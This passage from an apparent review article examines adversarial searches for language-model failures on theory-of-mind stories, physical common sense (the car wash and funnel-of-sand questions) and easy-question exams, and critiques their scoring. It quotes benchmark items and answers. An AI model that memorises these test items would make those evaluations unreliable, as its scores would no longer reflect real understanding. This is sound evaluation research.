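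Each action has preconditions. Nobody can enter a room they are already in, for example. Each action also updates a record of the world, a record of what every person believes about it, and a record of what every person thinks the others believe. When some fact x changes to a new value v, the rules are roughly these:

b₁(p, x) becomes v if p witnessed the change, and otherwise stays the same

b₂(p, q, x) becomes v if p and q both witnessed the change, and otherwise stays the same

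Here b₁(p, x) is what person p believes about x, and b₂(p, q, x) is what p thinks q believes about x. The witnesses are normally the people in the room.

In one of the published examples, David and Sarah enter a study, and Sarah puts a prototype in a metal filing cabinet. David leaves. Mark comes in and moves the prototype to a wooden chest. Applying the rules gives this record:

| After this event | Prototype | David's belief | Sarah's belief | Mark's belief | What Sarah thinks David believes |
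|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah puts the prototype away | cabinet | cabinet | cabinet | not there yet | cabinet |
| David leaves | cabinet | cabinet | cabinet | not there yet | cabinet |
| Mark moves the prototype | chest | cabinet | chest | chest | cabinet |

The program fills in question templates, such as "In which container will Sarah search for the prototype?", and takes the answers from the record. GPT-4o correctly answered that David would look in the cabinet and Mark in the chest. But it also answered that Sarah would look in the cabinet, although she was in the room when Mark moved the prototype. It was right about David's false belief but wrong about Sarah's true one, much as GPT-3.5 got a false belief right and a true belief wrong in Ullman's stories.

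The stories are also less predictable because a character can watch an action in secret, or be in the room but miss an action through distraction. The other characters don't know this, so they are wrong about what that character saw.

Sclar and colleagues checked 100 questions from 12 stories by hand and agreed with 99% of the computed answers. This is good evidence that the program applies its rules correctly, though 12 stories are too few to include every combination of actions. The rules themselves are sometimes open to dispute. In another published example, Charlotte paints a vase with gold designs and then glues diamonds around its neck. Addison secretly witnesses the gluing "and only this action". Anyone watching would presumably notice the gold designs too, so readers might reject an answer that treats Addison as unaware of them.

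Someone also has to program the effects of every new kind of action. Many actions have the same effect on beliefs, which reduces the work. For example, peeling an apple and covering it in chocolate both change how the apple looks, so one rule works for both.

### Searching through unfinished stories

The program looks for hard stories with A*, a search method best known from route planning. It starts with an empty story and repeatedly extends the most promising unfinished one by three actions. The most promising story s is the one with the lowest value of

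f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

The first term, g(s), is the share of questions about the unfinished story that the target model answers correctly. The second is a penalty for stories that are unlikely to meet the tester's conditions, such as having exactly three people and two rooms:

h(s) = α × (1 − share of random continuations that meet the conditions)

Sclar and colleagues tried 50 random continuations each time and set α to 0.1. Suppose the model answers 40% of the questions about one unfinished story correctly, and 20 of the story's 50 continuations fail to meet the conditions. Then f is 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.44. A second story with 45% accuracy, all of whose continuations meet the conditions, scores 0.45. The program extends the first story because its lower accuracy outweighs the risk of ending up with the wrong number of people.

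In route planning, g is the distance already travelled, which can only grow, and A* is guaranteed to find the shortest route if h, its estimate of the distance left, is never too high. The program has no similar guarantee of finding the hardest story, because a model's accuracy can go up or down as a story gets longer and the program examines only some of the possible extensions. It could use at most 50 evaluations for each finished story, and a story could contain at most 15 actions.

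### The 0% and the 9%

Sclar and colleagues ran the search against Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x7B. They used nine sets of actions, each with and without secret watching and distraction, for 18 conditions of 90 stories each. The paper opens with the lowest scores that Llama and GPT-4o got in any condition. Llama scored 0% on stories where people move objects between containers and may be secretly watched or distracted. GPT-4o scored 9% on stories where people move objects between both containers and rooms, without secret watching or distraction.

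Both models scored highest on stories about private conversations, GPT-4o at 77% and Llama at 75%. The plain average over the 18 conditions is about 38% for GPT-4o and 30% for Llama. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that GPT-4o's accuracy dropped to "up to 9%", which wrongly implies that 9% was its highest score rather than its lowest.

Even the averages come from stories selected for the model's errors. A model that answered yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would get all four questions about a story wrong one time in 16. A program that tried 50 unrelated stories and kept the worst would have a 96% chance of finding one on which the model scored 0%, although the model would be right half the time overall.

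Sclar and colleagues also drew random samples of 1,000 questions from the stories found for each model, and tested all three models on every sample:

| Stories found by searching against | Llama's score | GPT-4o's score | Mixtral's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 57% | 68% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 61% | 32% |
| Mixtral | 68% | 74% | 30% |

Llama scored 57% and GPT-4o 61% on the stories built to be hard for them, far above the headline figures. Part of the difference is probably because these samples include questions about what one person thinks another believes, which the search hadn't targeted.

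The difficulty of the stories transfers only partly from one model to another. Every model did worst on the stories built against it, as in the study with 18 adversaries. GPT-4o scored seven points lower on stories built against it than on stories built against Llama, while Mixtral's score was about the same whichever model the search targeted. The table can't show how much of the difficulty transferred, because that would require each model's score on unselected stories.

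The wording of the stories also affects accuracy. ExploreToM can have a language model turn the bare list of actions into natural prose, checking after each step that the beliefs still hold. The rewriting raised average accuracy by 12 points to 61%, and in one condition from 12% to 73%. Some of the improvement came from rewritten stories that made a character's knowledge more explicit. Some would probably have followed from any change, because the search had picked stories that the model failed in their original wording. Human agreement with the computed answers fell to 89% on the rewritten stories. Still, failure on a bare list of actions is fairly weak evidence that a model would misjudge the same situation in an ordinary story.

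### What chance would have found

A tester who assembles these actions at random will mostly get stories that don't test beliefs. Sclar and colleagues generated random stories in which people only enter, leave and move objects between containers. They counted a story as needing no theory of mind if every belief question about it had the same answer no matter which character it was about. They report that 78% to 87% of the stories met this criterion, but their detailed figures range from about 69% with four people and four movements to 87% with two of each. About nine in ten questions had the same answer for everyone.

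This case for searching is weaker than it looks, because the program can check whether characters' beliefs differ without querying a language model. A tester could generate stories at random, discard those in which everyone believes the same things, and still have a random sample from a known test distribution.

The other comparison with random generation used Llama and half of the 162 combinations of actions and conditions. For each combination, one method built 50 stories with A*, while the other generated complete stories at random and kept the 50 hardest. Both could use up to 2,500 accuracy evaluations. The A* stories were only two percentage points harder and, on average, 1.6 actions shorter.

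The comparisons suggest that the gain comes mainly from two simple steps: choosing situations where beliefs can differ and keeping the stories that the model gets wrong. Using unfinished stories to steer the search adds little. As with the tray stories, a step-by-step search needs some hint of where the failures are, and the model's accuracy on the first part of a story seems to be a weak guide to its accuracy on the whole story.

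The difference may also be small because generating stories and keeping the hardest is itself a form of adversarial search. If that already brings accuracy close to the lowest level these stories allow, A* can't lower it much further. The comparison doesn't include unselected stories, so the advantage of either method over plain random sampling is unknown.

### Mistakes about things everyone saw

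Sclar and colleagues searched for stories that expose failures of theory of mind, but about half of the questions in the stories they found had the same answer for every character, and the models did worse on those. GPT-4o answered 58% of the questions correctly when the answer depended on the character, but only 37% when it didn't. Llama scored 49% and 31%, and Mixtral 45% and 26%. Keeping track of where things are should be enough to answer a question that has the same answer for every character. Sclar and colleagues concluded that the models lack robust state tracking and may need it before they can reason reliably about beliefs.

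The selection method alone could produce this pattern. Suppose three people all watch the prototype go into the chest, but the model treats it as still in the cabinet. That one mistake makes all three answers wrong, and the story scores 0%. If one of the three had left early and still believed it was in the cabinet, the same mistake would produce the right answer for that person, and the story would score 33%. A search for the lowest accuracy would select the first story over the second. The 37% and 58% therefore describe the stories that the search kept, and don't establish that state tracking is generally harder for GPT-4o than reasoning about beliefs.

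The two groups of questions also don't cleanly separate the two abilities. The question about Sarah is in the group where the answer depends on the character, because David would look elsewhere. But a model that gave the prototype's actual location, without taking beliefs into account, would have answered it correctly. A model that tends to treat characters in such stories as mistaken may fail a question that has the same answer for every character, even if it tracks where everything is. ExploreToM can also generate direct questions about where an object is now, which would help tell these explanations apart.

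*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026), which did not select stories in this way, points to the opposite conclusion. Models had to extract facts and beliefs from stories, and every model was better at extracting facts about the world than at extracting what the characters believed.

### Supplying the right states

If poor state tracking causes belief errors, a model should make fewer of them when a program does the tracking. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a method called PDDL-MIND. PDDL is a formal language for describing actions, their preconditions and their effects.

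A language model translates the opening situation into PDDL, then translates the events. A program carries out the events one by one, skips any that are impossible, and records the result of each. The language model then receives this record and answers the question. In an intermediate version, the model receives only the translated events and works out their results itself.

Yi and colleagues used three existing tests. MMToM-QA describes one person moving around a home, MuMa-ToM has several people who act and talk, and FANToM consists of conversations that people join and leave. GPT-4o's scores were:

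| Test | GPT-4o reasoning alone | With translated events | With verified states | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMToM-QA | 61.4% | 77.4% | 88.3% | 82.5% |
| MuMa-ToM | 41.8% | 79.6% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| FANToM | 45.3% | 74.7% | 80.0% | 87.5% |

The first FANToM figure is an average over a slightly different mix of questions, on which the full method scored 78.5%. On all three tests, translating the events helped more than verifying the states. GPT-4o apparently had more trouble extracting a clear sequence of events from the text than working out the consequences of those events.

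Yi and colleagues then inspected 40 of the remaining errors, 20 each from MMToM-QA and MuMa-ToM. In 13 cases the record was wrong or incomplete. In one of these, the translation treated a kitchen cabinet as a room, so the program rejected the attempts to open it. In the other 27 cases the record was right, but the model reasoned badly from it. For example, Karen opens a microwave containing a bag of chips and closes it without taking them. When asked whether she was looking for chips or a remote control, GPT-4o answered chips. This is a failure of the reverse planning described earlier, because someone who wanted chips would have taken them. The full method still got about 12% of the answers on these two tests wrong, and Yi and colleagues estimate that perfect records would reduce this to about 8%.

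They conclude that current tests mainly penalise unreliable parsing and state tracking. The evidence is mixed. On MMToM-QA, most of the gain came from questions about goals, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 85.7%. Accuracy on belief questions rose only from 85.3% to 91.0%. The MuMa-ToM results support the conclusion better, because GPT-4o's accuracy on belief questions rose from 57.8% to 88.7%.

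Besides the state of the world, the record lists which objects each person has seen and which remarks each person has heard. Working out what someone has seen or heard is a large part of working out what they know, so the program does some of the reasoning about people's beliefs as well as tracking the world. The method might therefore have fixed GPT-4o's mistake about Sarah even if the model had correctly tracked the prototype's location throughout. Yi and colleagues did not test the method on ExploreToM's stories.

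Some errors persist even when the model has identified the mental state correctly. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B recognised characters' mental states in 99.4% of short stories but correctly predicted their behaviour in only 28.9%. Reminding the model of the mental state raised correct predictions to 63.2%. The model evidently had the information but often didn't apply it, so faulty state tracking can't explain these errors.

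### Training on the stories

ExploreToM can produce training data as easily as tests. Sclar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 79,700 questions with computed answers. The model's score rose from 68% to 95% on ToMi, an older collection of stories about moved objects, and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, which nests beliefs more deeply. It gained six points on BigToM and nothing on FANToM. Sclar and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement on FANToM to its conversations, which are much longer than the training stories.

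ToMi uses only three of ExploreToM's actions, so its stories closely resemble the training data. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) tested transfer to less similar tasks after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. Training a small model this way on ExploreToM improved its answers to other ExploreToM questions, but its accuracy on FANToM fell from 27% to 14.5%.

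High scores on the stories don't require much visible reasoning either. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained models of several sizes on 3,200 questions, 1,200 of them from ExploreToM. The smallest had about half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a language model. Reinforcement learning raised its score on ExploreToM's bare stories from 61% to 93%, while its written reasoning shrank to little of substance. GPT-4o scored 67%. On the versions in natural prose, the smallest model reached only 73% after training.

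Lu and colleagues left out the yes-or-no questions because the answers in the published data were heavily skewed. A search can create such a skew. If the target model tends to say yes, the stories it fails will tend to be those where the answer is no. Another model can then score well by saying no, much as a model could by exploiting the writing habits that adversarial filtering was meant to remove.

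Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues (2026), in *OSCToM*, suspect that A* tends to find stories with a lot of information rather than a difficult conflict between beliefs. They replaced it with a generator that learns from rewards, which come from small classifiers that rate features such as deception and nested beliefs. The generator therefore looks for stories that seem difficult, whether or not the target model fails on them. A small model trained on the results scored 76% on FANToM, which they compare with the 0.2% that Sclar and colleagues report. The two figures probably measure different things. FANToM has a strict score that counts a conversation only if the model answers every type of question about it correctly. A score near zero is much more plausible on that measure than as an average over questions.

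### How newer models do

In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on stories written in ExploreToM's language, but did not search for hard ones. They used 440 items involving false beliefs, each with a story and several questions. A model passed an item only if it answered every question correctly.

| Model | Items passed | Share |
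|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 370 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 356 | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 355 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 338 | 77% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 44 | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 7% |

The scoring is strict. If every item had five questions and the errors were independent, a model would have to answer nearly 97% of the questions correctly to pass 84% of the items. The low scores of the two small models from 2024 show that the stories can be hard even without a search, so the better results of the four models from 2025 reflect real progress. Those results can't be compared directly with GPT-4o's 61%, because GPT-4o was tested on stories selected for its errors.

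Slater and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the model had to direct the characters and move the objects until someone ended up with a given false belief. GPT-5 managed this for 350 of the 440 items, including 74 of the 102 on which it had answered at least one question about the finished story wrongly. In most of those 102 cases, the model could create a combination of beliefs that it had failed to identify in a story, which suggests that the wrong answers didn't come from a general inability to represent such beliefs.

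A more recent model did well on a game that requires players to keep track of each other's knowledge. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model different professions and had them try to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded almost every time when both players, or only one, had been told the other's profession. When neither had been told, it did poorly unless the instructions told it to consider the other player's knowledge. Weaker models often played as if the other player shared their private information.

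Slater and colleagues leave running a search like ExploreToM's on newer models to future work. Even without such a search, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 70 of the 440 items, so a program that looked for its failures would have many to find.

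## The car wash question and automated search for physical oversights

ExploreToM can compute the right answers for its stories, but no program can do this for everyday errands in general. The best-known counterexample about an errand came from a person. In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chatbots about wanting to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that all four (Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral) recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

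The question spread quickly. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, written for Opper, a company that provides access to many models, Wunderlich asked 53 models the question ten times each. Five models correctly chose driving every time, and 33 never did. Nearly all the wrong answers gave the same reasons, that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. In an earlier round with one answer per model, Perplexity's Sonar gave the right answer for a bad reason. It chose driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than the drive. In the ten later runs it gave the same argument but chose walking.

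Only 71.5% of 10,000 people given the same two options chose driving. Many probably answered in a hurry, but the question is still a weaker counterexample than its fame suggests. Some social media users also called it unclear, according to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge*. That complaint is harder to defend because the other readings are strained. One reading has the car already at the car wash, but then its owner couldn't drive it there.

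### Distance against purpose

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the distance influences the answer. They tested seven models with public weights on three errands: washing a car 100 metres away, filling its tank 50 metres away, and replacing a flat tyre 80 metres away. They worded each errand six ways, giving 18 prompts per model. The team includes the three researchers who looked for unstated requirements in the activations of Qwen3-14B.

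The models didn't write out an answer. The researchers added "Final:" after each prompt and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive s means the model favours walking. Six of the seven models favoured driving on only 9 of their combined 108 prompts, and on none of the car wash prompts. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving on 16 of its 18 prompts.

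The tyre errand is a doubtful test because driving on a flat tyre can ruin the wheel. Li and colleagues themselves list driving on a flat tyre elsewhere in the paper as an example of a plan that ignores a requirement. Excluding this errand makes the result starker, with the six models right on only 3 of 72 prompts.

The researchers next moved the car wash to 14 different distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they asked the same question about a coffee shop. Someone who wants coffee should walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far, but someone who wants a clean car should drive at any distance. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, s would stay below zero throughout. In fact, s fell with distance in much the same way for both errands:

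s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee, d) + δ

Here d is the distance and δ is a roughly constant shift towards driving, between −2.0 and −10.1 depending on the model.

| Model | Right answers out of 18 | Shortest distance at which it favours driving to the car wash | Same for the coffee shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 1 km | 10 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 200 m | 1 km |
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 500 m | 3 km |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 2 km | 5 km |
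| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 1 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 3 km | never |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16 | 10 m | 500 m |

The purpose of the trip does affect the answer. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B favoured walking by odds of about 4,400 to 1 when the trip was for coffee and about 130 to 1 when it was to the car wash. The need to bring the car greatly reduced the odds of walking, but the short distance had a larger effect.

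Li and colleagues emphasise that the two curves have the same shape, with correlations of 0.80 or more. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two curves that fall over the same distances will correlate. Six models switched from walking to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, which is stronger evidence because the right answer is the same at every distance. The researchers also argue that GPT-OSS-120B has no better grasp of the requirement than the other models and gets the answer right because it has little preference for walking. That may be so, but its s stayed below zero at every distance to the car wash, and a model can respect a requirement while being more confident about a long drive than a short one.

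The scoring method probably exaggerates the errors, because the models had no chance to reason before answering. GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking to a coffee shop 100 kilometres away, which it would be very unlikely to recommend in a full reply. The method can also make a model look better than it is. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving for all six wordings of the car wash question, but when Wunderlich had it give reasons and choose, it chose driving only once in ten runs.

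Tests with written answers support the main finding. Li and colleagues wrote versions of 19 everyday situations with a strong, medium or weak cue. In the car wash question, for example, the car wash was 50 metres, ten minutes' walk or two miles away. Average accuracy over 14 models was 70.0% with the strong cue, 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak cue.

They also gave ten models 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the unstated requirement. For example, replacing a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp reverses the answer. The models did worst when something had to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash. They respected this kind of requirement 73% of the time, compared with 92% to over 99% for the other kinds. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro respected it every time, and GPT-5.4 did 47% of the time. When asked whether to walk or drive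 across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving 46% of the time on average.

Overall, all ten models more often made the opposite mistake of following a requirement that the edit had removed. They did this in 12% to 39% of runs, compared with 10% for human raters. So, as with the boat that needs repair, some right answers to the car wash question may come from caution alone. Asking about buying a gift card at the car wash would show this.

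The car wash question itself is not among the 100 pairs. Li and colleagues required at least four of five raters to agree on each answer, as well as high confidence and reasonably natural wording. The car wash candidate did not pass these checks even after a rewrite, though the published log doesn't record which one it failed.

Instructions can greatly change the answer. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of several prompts, and without instructions it never recommended driving. It recommended driving 30% of the time when told where the car was parked, along with other facts about the user, and 85% of the time when told to write down the situation, task, action and result. In those 85%, 17 answers, the model had always described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three wrong answers it had described it as getting the person there.

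A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), found that the same instruction worked every time with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but in only 0% or 30% of runs, depending on the user profile, when it was placed inside the long prompt of an interview-coaching product. Other lines in that prompt encouraged the model to put its conclusion first. In one run, the model recommended walking and then correctly explained why the car had to be at the car wash.

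### After the question became famous

Later models often get the question right, but not reliably. Opper now runs a site where visitors can poll many models at once, and its undated results vary. In *I Want to Wash My Car*, an Opper poll of 35 models, 22 recommended walking and 12 recommended driving. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended walking in a poll of four models but driving in a poll of seven, all of which chose driving. Grok 4.3 was one of those seven, but it recommended walking in another poll, where Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 all chose driving. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, recommended driving in a separate poll.

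A single right answer in such a poll is weak evidence. Of the 11 models that chose driving in Wunderlich's first round, only five did so in all ten later runs.

Models may also have seen the question by now. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, says that it no longer works because it appeared on Reddit and "it's been learned". The polls suggest that this is only partly true. Her colleague Chris Hay attributes most failures to small models and to chatbots with their "thinking" mode switched off. Even if every new model passed, this would reveal little about how models handle errands that haven't been discussed online. When models answer an altered riddle as if it were the original, the mistake depends on one well-known puzzle. The car wash question resembles many ordinary questions about short trips, so there should be many more like it to find.

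### Models that write the traps

In automated red-teaming, one model writes test questions, the target model answers them, and a third model judges the answers. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez et al., 2022) introduced the approach to find offensive and otherwise harmful replies. A common-sense test can use the same loop, but the judge needs the right answer to each new question. One solution is to choose the answer first and have the program vary the rest of the question.

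Wu and colleagues built SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests that each depend on something impossible. They kept the impossibility fixed and had models rewrite the story around it. In one group of requests, a tool lacks a property the task requires, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water. In another, the surroundings stop the tool from working, as when someone tries to light a lighter 50 metres under water. The rest involve impossible timing or biology, such as buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, or a substitute that no institution would accept, such as a photograph of banknotes.

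The program works as follows:

1. Experts write the first requests, called seeds, and state what is impossible in each. A language model writes more seeds, and filters reject those that closely resemble earlier ones.
2. Three model-based checkers examine each request. The first confirms that the action is still impossible. The second confirms that the problem remains when the numbers are removed, and that no ordinary part of the request can be answered without facing it. The third rates how natural the request sounds.
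3. A solver answers the request, and a judge that has the right answer labels the reply. Four models take turns as the solver: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.
4. If the solver fails and the request sounds natural, the request qualifies. If the solver fails but the request sounds artificial, a model rewrites it to read better. If the solver sees the problem at once, a model rewrites the request to hide it better. Each rewrite must keep the impossibility and the numbers, and then goes back to step 2.
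5. The solver and judge repeat each qualifying request five times, to exclude accidental failures. The program keeps up to five of the best versions of each seed.

The search requires only right-or-wrong judgments of the model's answers, not its probabilities. It also produces families of similar items. If most seeds supplied five versions, the 1,145 requests come from only about 230 seeds. Like tray stories that share a plot, requests from the same seed are not independent, so the full set provides less evidence than 1,145 independent requests would.

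All four solvers were also among the 12 models later tested, so the program had selected some of the requests because these models got them wrong. If a quarter of the requests had been selected because Claude Opus 4.7 got them wrong, and it failed all of those again, its overall score of 54.8% would mean it scored 73% on the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 also wrote and rewrote the requests and judged the answers during construction, so its overlapping roles could have raised or lowered its score.

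### Sand in a funnel

Wu and colleagues print a finished request with the same flaw as the slotted-spoon one, whose finished version they leave out. A landscaping project needs 300 kilograms of sand from a yard 120 metres away. A worker will carry it in a funnel, at most 8 kilograms at a time, walking 60 steps a minute with a 70-centimetre stride. Each trip costs 8 yuan. The user asks how many trips are needed, what they will cost, and how to schedule the workers to finish within an hour.

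The sand would pour out of the funnel on the way, because the funnel has an open outlet six centimetres wide. The arithmetic is easy. If the funnel held the sand, the job would take 38 trips and cost 304 yuan. A round trip lasts nearly six minutes, so one worker could make ten in an hour and the job would need four workers.

A model passes if it points out the problem immediately and doesn't do the pointless calculation. If it points out the problem early but calculates anyway, the judge labels the answer "sycophantic compliance". The judge has separate labels for answers that mention the problem only after working on the numbers at length, answers that never mention it, and refusals without a sound explanation.

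The best model avoided the trap in 54.8% of requests, and eight of the 12 models avoided it in less than 30%. The table gives results for six of the models. Its last column appears to include both answers that mentioned the problem late and answers that never mentioned it, because the published rates would otherwise add up to more than 100%.

| Model | Avoided the trap | Mentioned the problem early but complied | Mentioned it late or never |
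|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 22.9% | 49.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% | 33.2% | 51.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 23.8% | 59.0% |

GLM-5.1 avoided only half as many traps as Claude Opus 4.7, but it overlooked the problem slightly less often. When it wrote that the sand would run out and then counted the trips anyway, its prediction about the sand was right. The last column is therefore a better test of a model's picture of the physical world than the first, and the two models score almost the same on it.

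The 54.8%, like the scores on Adversarial NLI, doesn't measure how reliable a model is in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues state that they did not design the benchmark to estimate everyday failure rates.

They also found that requests contained six numbers on average, and that models avoided fewer traps in requests with more numbers. This fits the idea that numbers lead a model to calculate. However, requests with more numbers may differ in other ways, and the researchers did not add numbers to otherwise identical requests. The experiment with distances to the car wash is better evidence that a cue can override a goal, because only the distance changed.

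### Asking again without the framing

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but that the framing of the task suppresses it. To test this, they took failed requests from four models and asked again in three ways. In the first, they warned the model that the task might contain an impossible premise and told it to judge feasibility before answering. In the second, they told the model that the request was a trap and asked it to find the impossible part. In the third, they dropped the story and asked only whether the central claim was realistic. For the funnel, they would ask whether a funnel can carry loose sand.

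The second and third prompts recovered more than 90% of the re-asked failures in all four models, but the researchers re-asked only the requests on which a model had mentioned the problem early and then complied. The third column below, calculated from the published rates, gives these requests as a share of all the model's failures.

| Model | Re-asked requests, as a share of all requests | As a share of its failures | Recovered with a warning | Recovered when told of the trap | Recovered without the story |
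|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 44.0% | 60% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 42.4% | 56% | 92.9% | 92.8% | 90.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2% | 24% | 60.1% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.1% | 21% | 89.6% | 90.4% | 91.3% |

The high recovery rates are unsurprising, since a model that has just written that sand will run out of a funnel evidently knows this. The rates show that such a model can decline the task when the prompt changes, but they don't explain why, in other cases, a model counted the trips and never mentioned the sand. For Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-R1, more than three quarters of the failures were never re-asked.

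In another experiment, the researchers put an instruction before all 1,145 requests, telling the model to check first whether the tools and conditions were suitable, and to stop if they weren't. The share of outright failures fell from 27.1% to 0.4% in GLM-5.1 and from 43.0% to 5.0% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The two models could apparently find the problem in most of these cases once told to check, so missing knowledge probably doesn't explain most of their failures.

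However, every request in the benchmark contains something impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. Li and colleagues found this to be a real danger when they told GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering. On their earlier set of 500 prompts, the instruction raised the share it answered correctly in all ten runs from 65.8% to 74.8%. On their 100 pairs, it hardly changed how often the model respected real requirements, but made it follow absent ones about five percentage points more often.

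The re-asking experiment needs similar controls. A tester could ask both whether a funnel can carry loose sand and whether a bucket can. If the model answers both correctly, it can tell a suitable container from an unsuitable one. The tester should also re-ask the requests where the model never mentioned the problem, and report those results separately. If the model still gets the funnel wrong when there is nothing to calculate, a gap in its knowledge becomes a much better explanation.

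### When the right answer is to refuse

The funnel request is hard to imagine as a real message. It specifies that the funnel "must remain open in its factory-default state", presumably because a worker could otherwise block the outlet. That condition makes the right answer clearer, but it also makes the request stranger. In another request, an expedition wants an economical way to navigate a site with a magnetic field of 15,000 gauss, about as strong as the field inside a hospital MRI scanner, and interference that extends for two kilometres. The model is supposed to know that a compass won't work there.

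The requests average 4.0 out of 5 for naturalness, but a language model gave these ratings, and it was instructed not to mark a request down just for containing an absurd action. In the study by Li and colleagues, people also gave the ordinary questions about 4.0. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the model's ratings are probably too lenient, since it rates requests about funnels full of sand as highly as people rate everyday errands. The original requests are in Chinese, so translation may account for some of the stiffness.

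Wu and colleagues found almost no correlation between naturalness and difficulty, which suggests that the difficulty doesn't come from strange wording. This is only mildly reassuring, because it depends on the same ratings and the program had already rejected the lowest-scoring requests.

The preferred answer is sometimes debatable too. In one request, a shopper wants to pay for 280 yuan of groceries with amusement-park tokens and asks what the bill will be after a discount of 30 yuan. The intended answer is that the supermarket won't accept the tokens. But the bill is 250 yuan however the shopper pays, and a helpful assistant would mention both facts. The second checker should have rejected this request because part of it is an ordinary question. Under the judge's instructions, lengthy calculation after an early objection is a failure, so an answer that corrects the shopper and then works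 out the bill in detail could fail.

The funnel example raises the same difficulty. Suppose a model replies that the sand will run out of the funnel, suggests a bucket, and calculates the number of trips with that instead. By the researchers' definition, this reply should pass because the plan no longer assumes that a funnel holds sand. A judge that follows its instructions literally might still label it as compliance. Many users would prefer this reply to a bare refusal.

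Judges can make such mistakes on a large scale. Li and colleagues removed the unstated requirement from a set of questions and had GPT-5.4 grade the answers, but still included a description of the requirement in its instructions. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When given only the question and the correct answer, it made no mistakes. SaliTrap's requests always contain the problem described to the judge, so this exact error can't occur there. But a judge given a particular objection to look for may still undervalue an answer that solves the user's problem in another way.

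All 12 models failed on 207 of the requests, or 18.1%. These could be the benchmark's best counterexamples, or requests where the expected answer is wrong or the judge is too strict. Only people can determine which, and Wu and colleagues report no human scores. Li and colleagues also used a language model to draft their questions, but had five people rate every version. Their final set excludes 41 of the 141 candidate scenarios.

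## Easy questions that some model got wrong

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google looked for failures on questions that people find easy. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they tested people as well as models. *Humanity's First Exam* presents 544 prompts, each based on a question that people typically answer in a minute or two. At least one model had failed each prompt.

The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions with a much stricter filter. Its organisers rejected any question that a leading model could answer, and GPT-4o initially scored 2.7%, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity’s Last Exam* (2026). A question qualified for the First Exam if any one of several models got it wrong even once.

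### From 321 seeds to 136 families

Kelly and colleagues started from popular social media posts that showed new models making elementary mistakes. They sorted a pilot set of 500 prompts into 23 abilities, such as counting objects, following a sequence of moves and basic physics. They wrote new questions, called seeds, for each ability. A seed had to be easy to explain and solvable by common sense or by looking, and a wrong answer had to seem absurd. At least one of five models also had to get the seed wrong at least once in four attempts.

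One wrong answer in 20 was therefore enough for a question to pass this filter. If each of the five models had only a 5% chance of getting a question wrong on each try, the question would pass 64% of the time. So the exam can include questions that every model usually answers correctly.

The researchers found 321 suitable seeds and tried to write four variants of each. A variant changes names, the order of clauses or the picture, and may change the right answer, but it should require the same ability and be about as difficult. At least one of seven models also had to fail each variant. Six seeds didn't yield four such variants, which left 315 families of five prompts.

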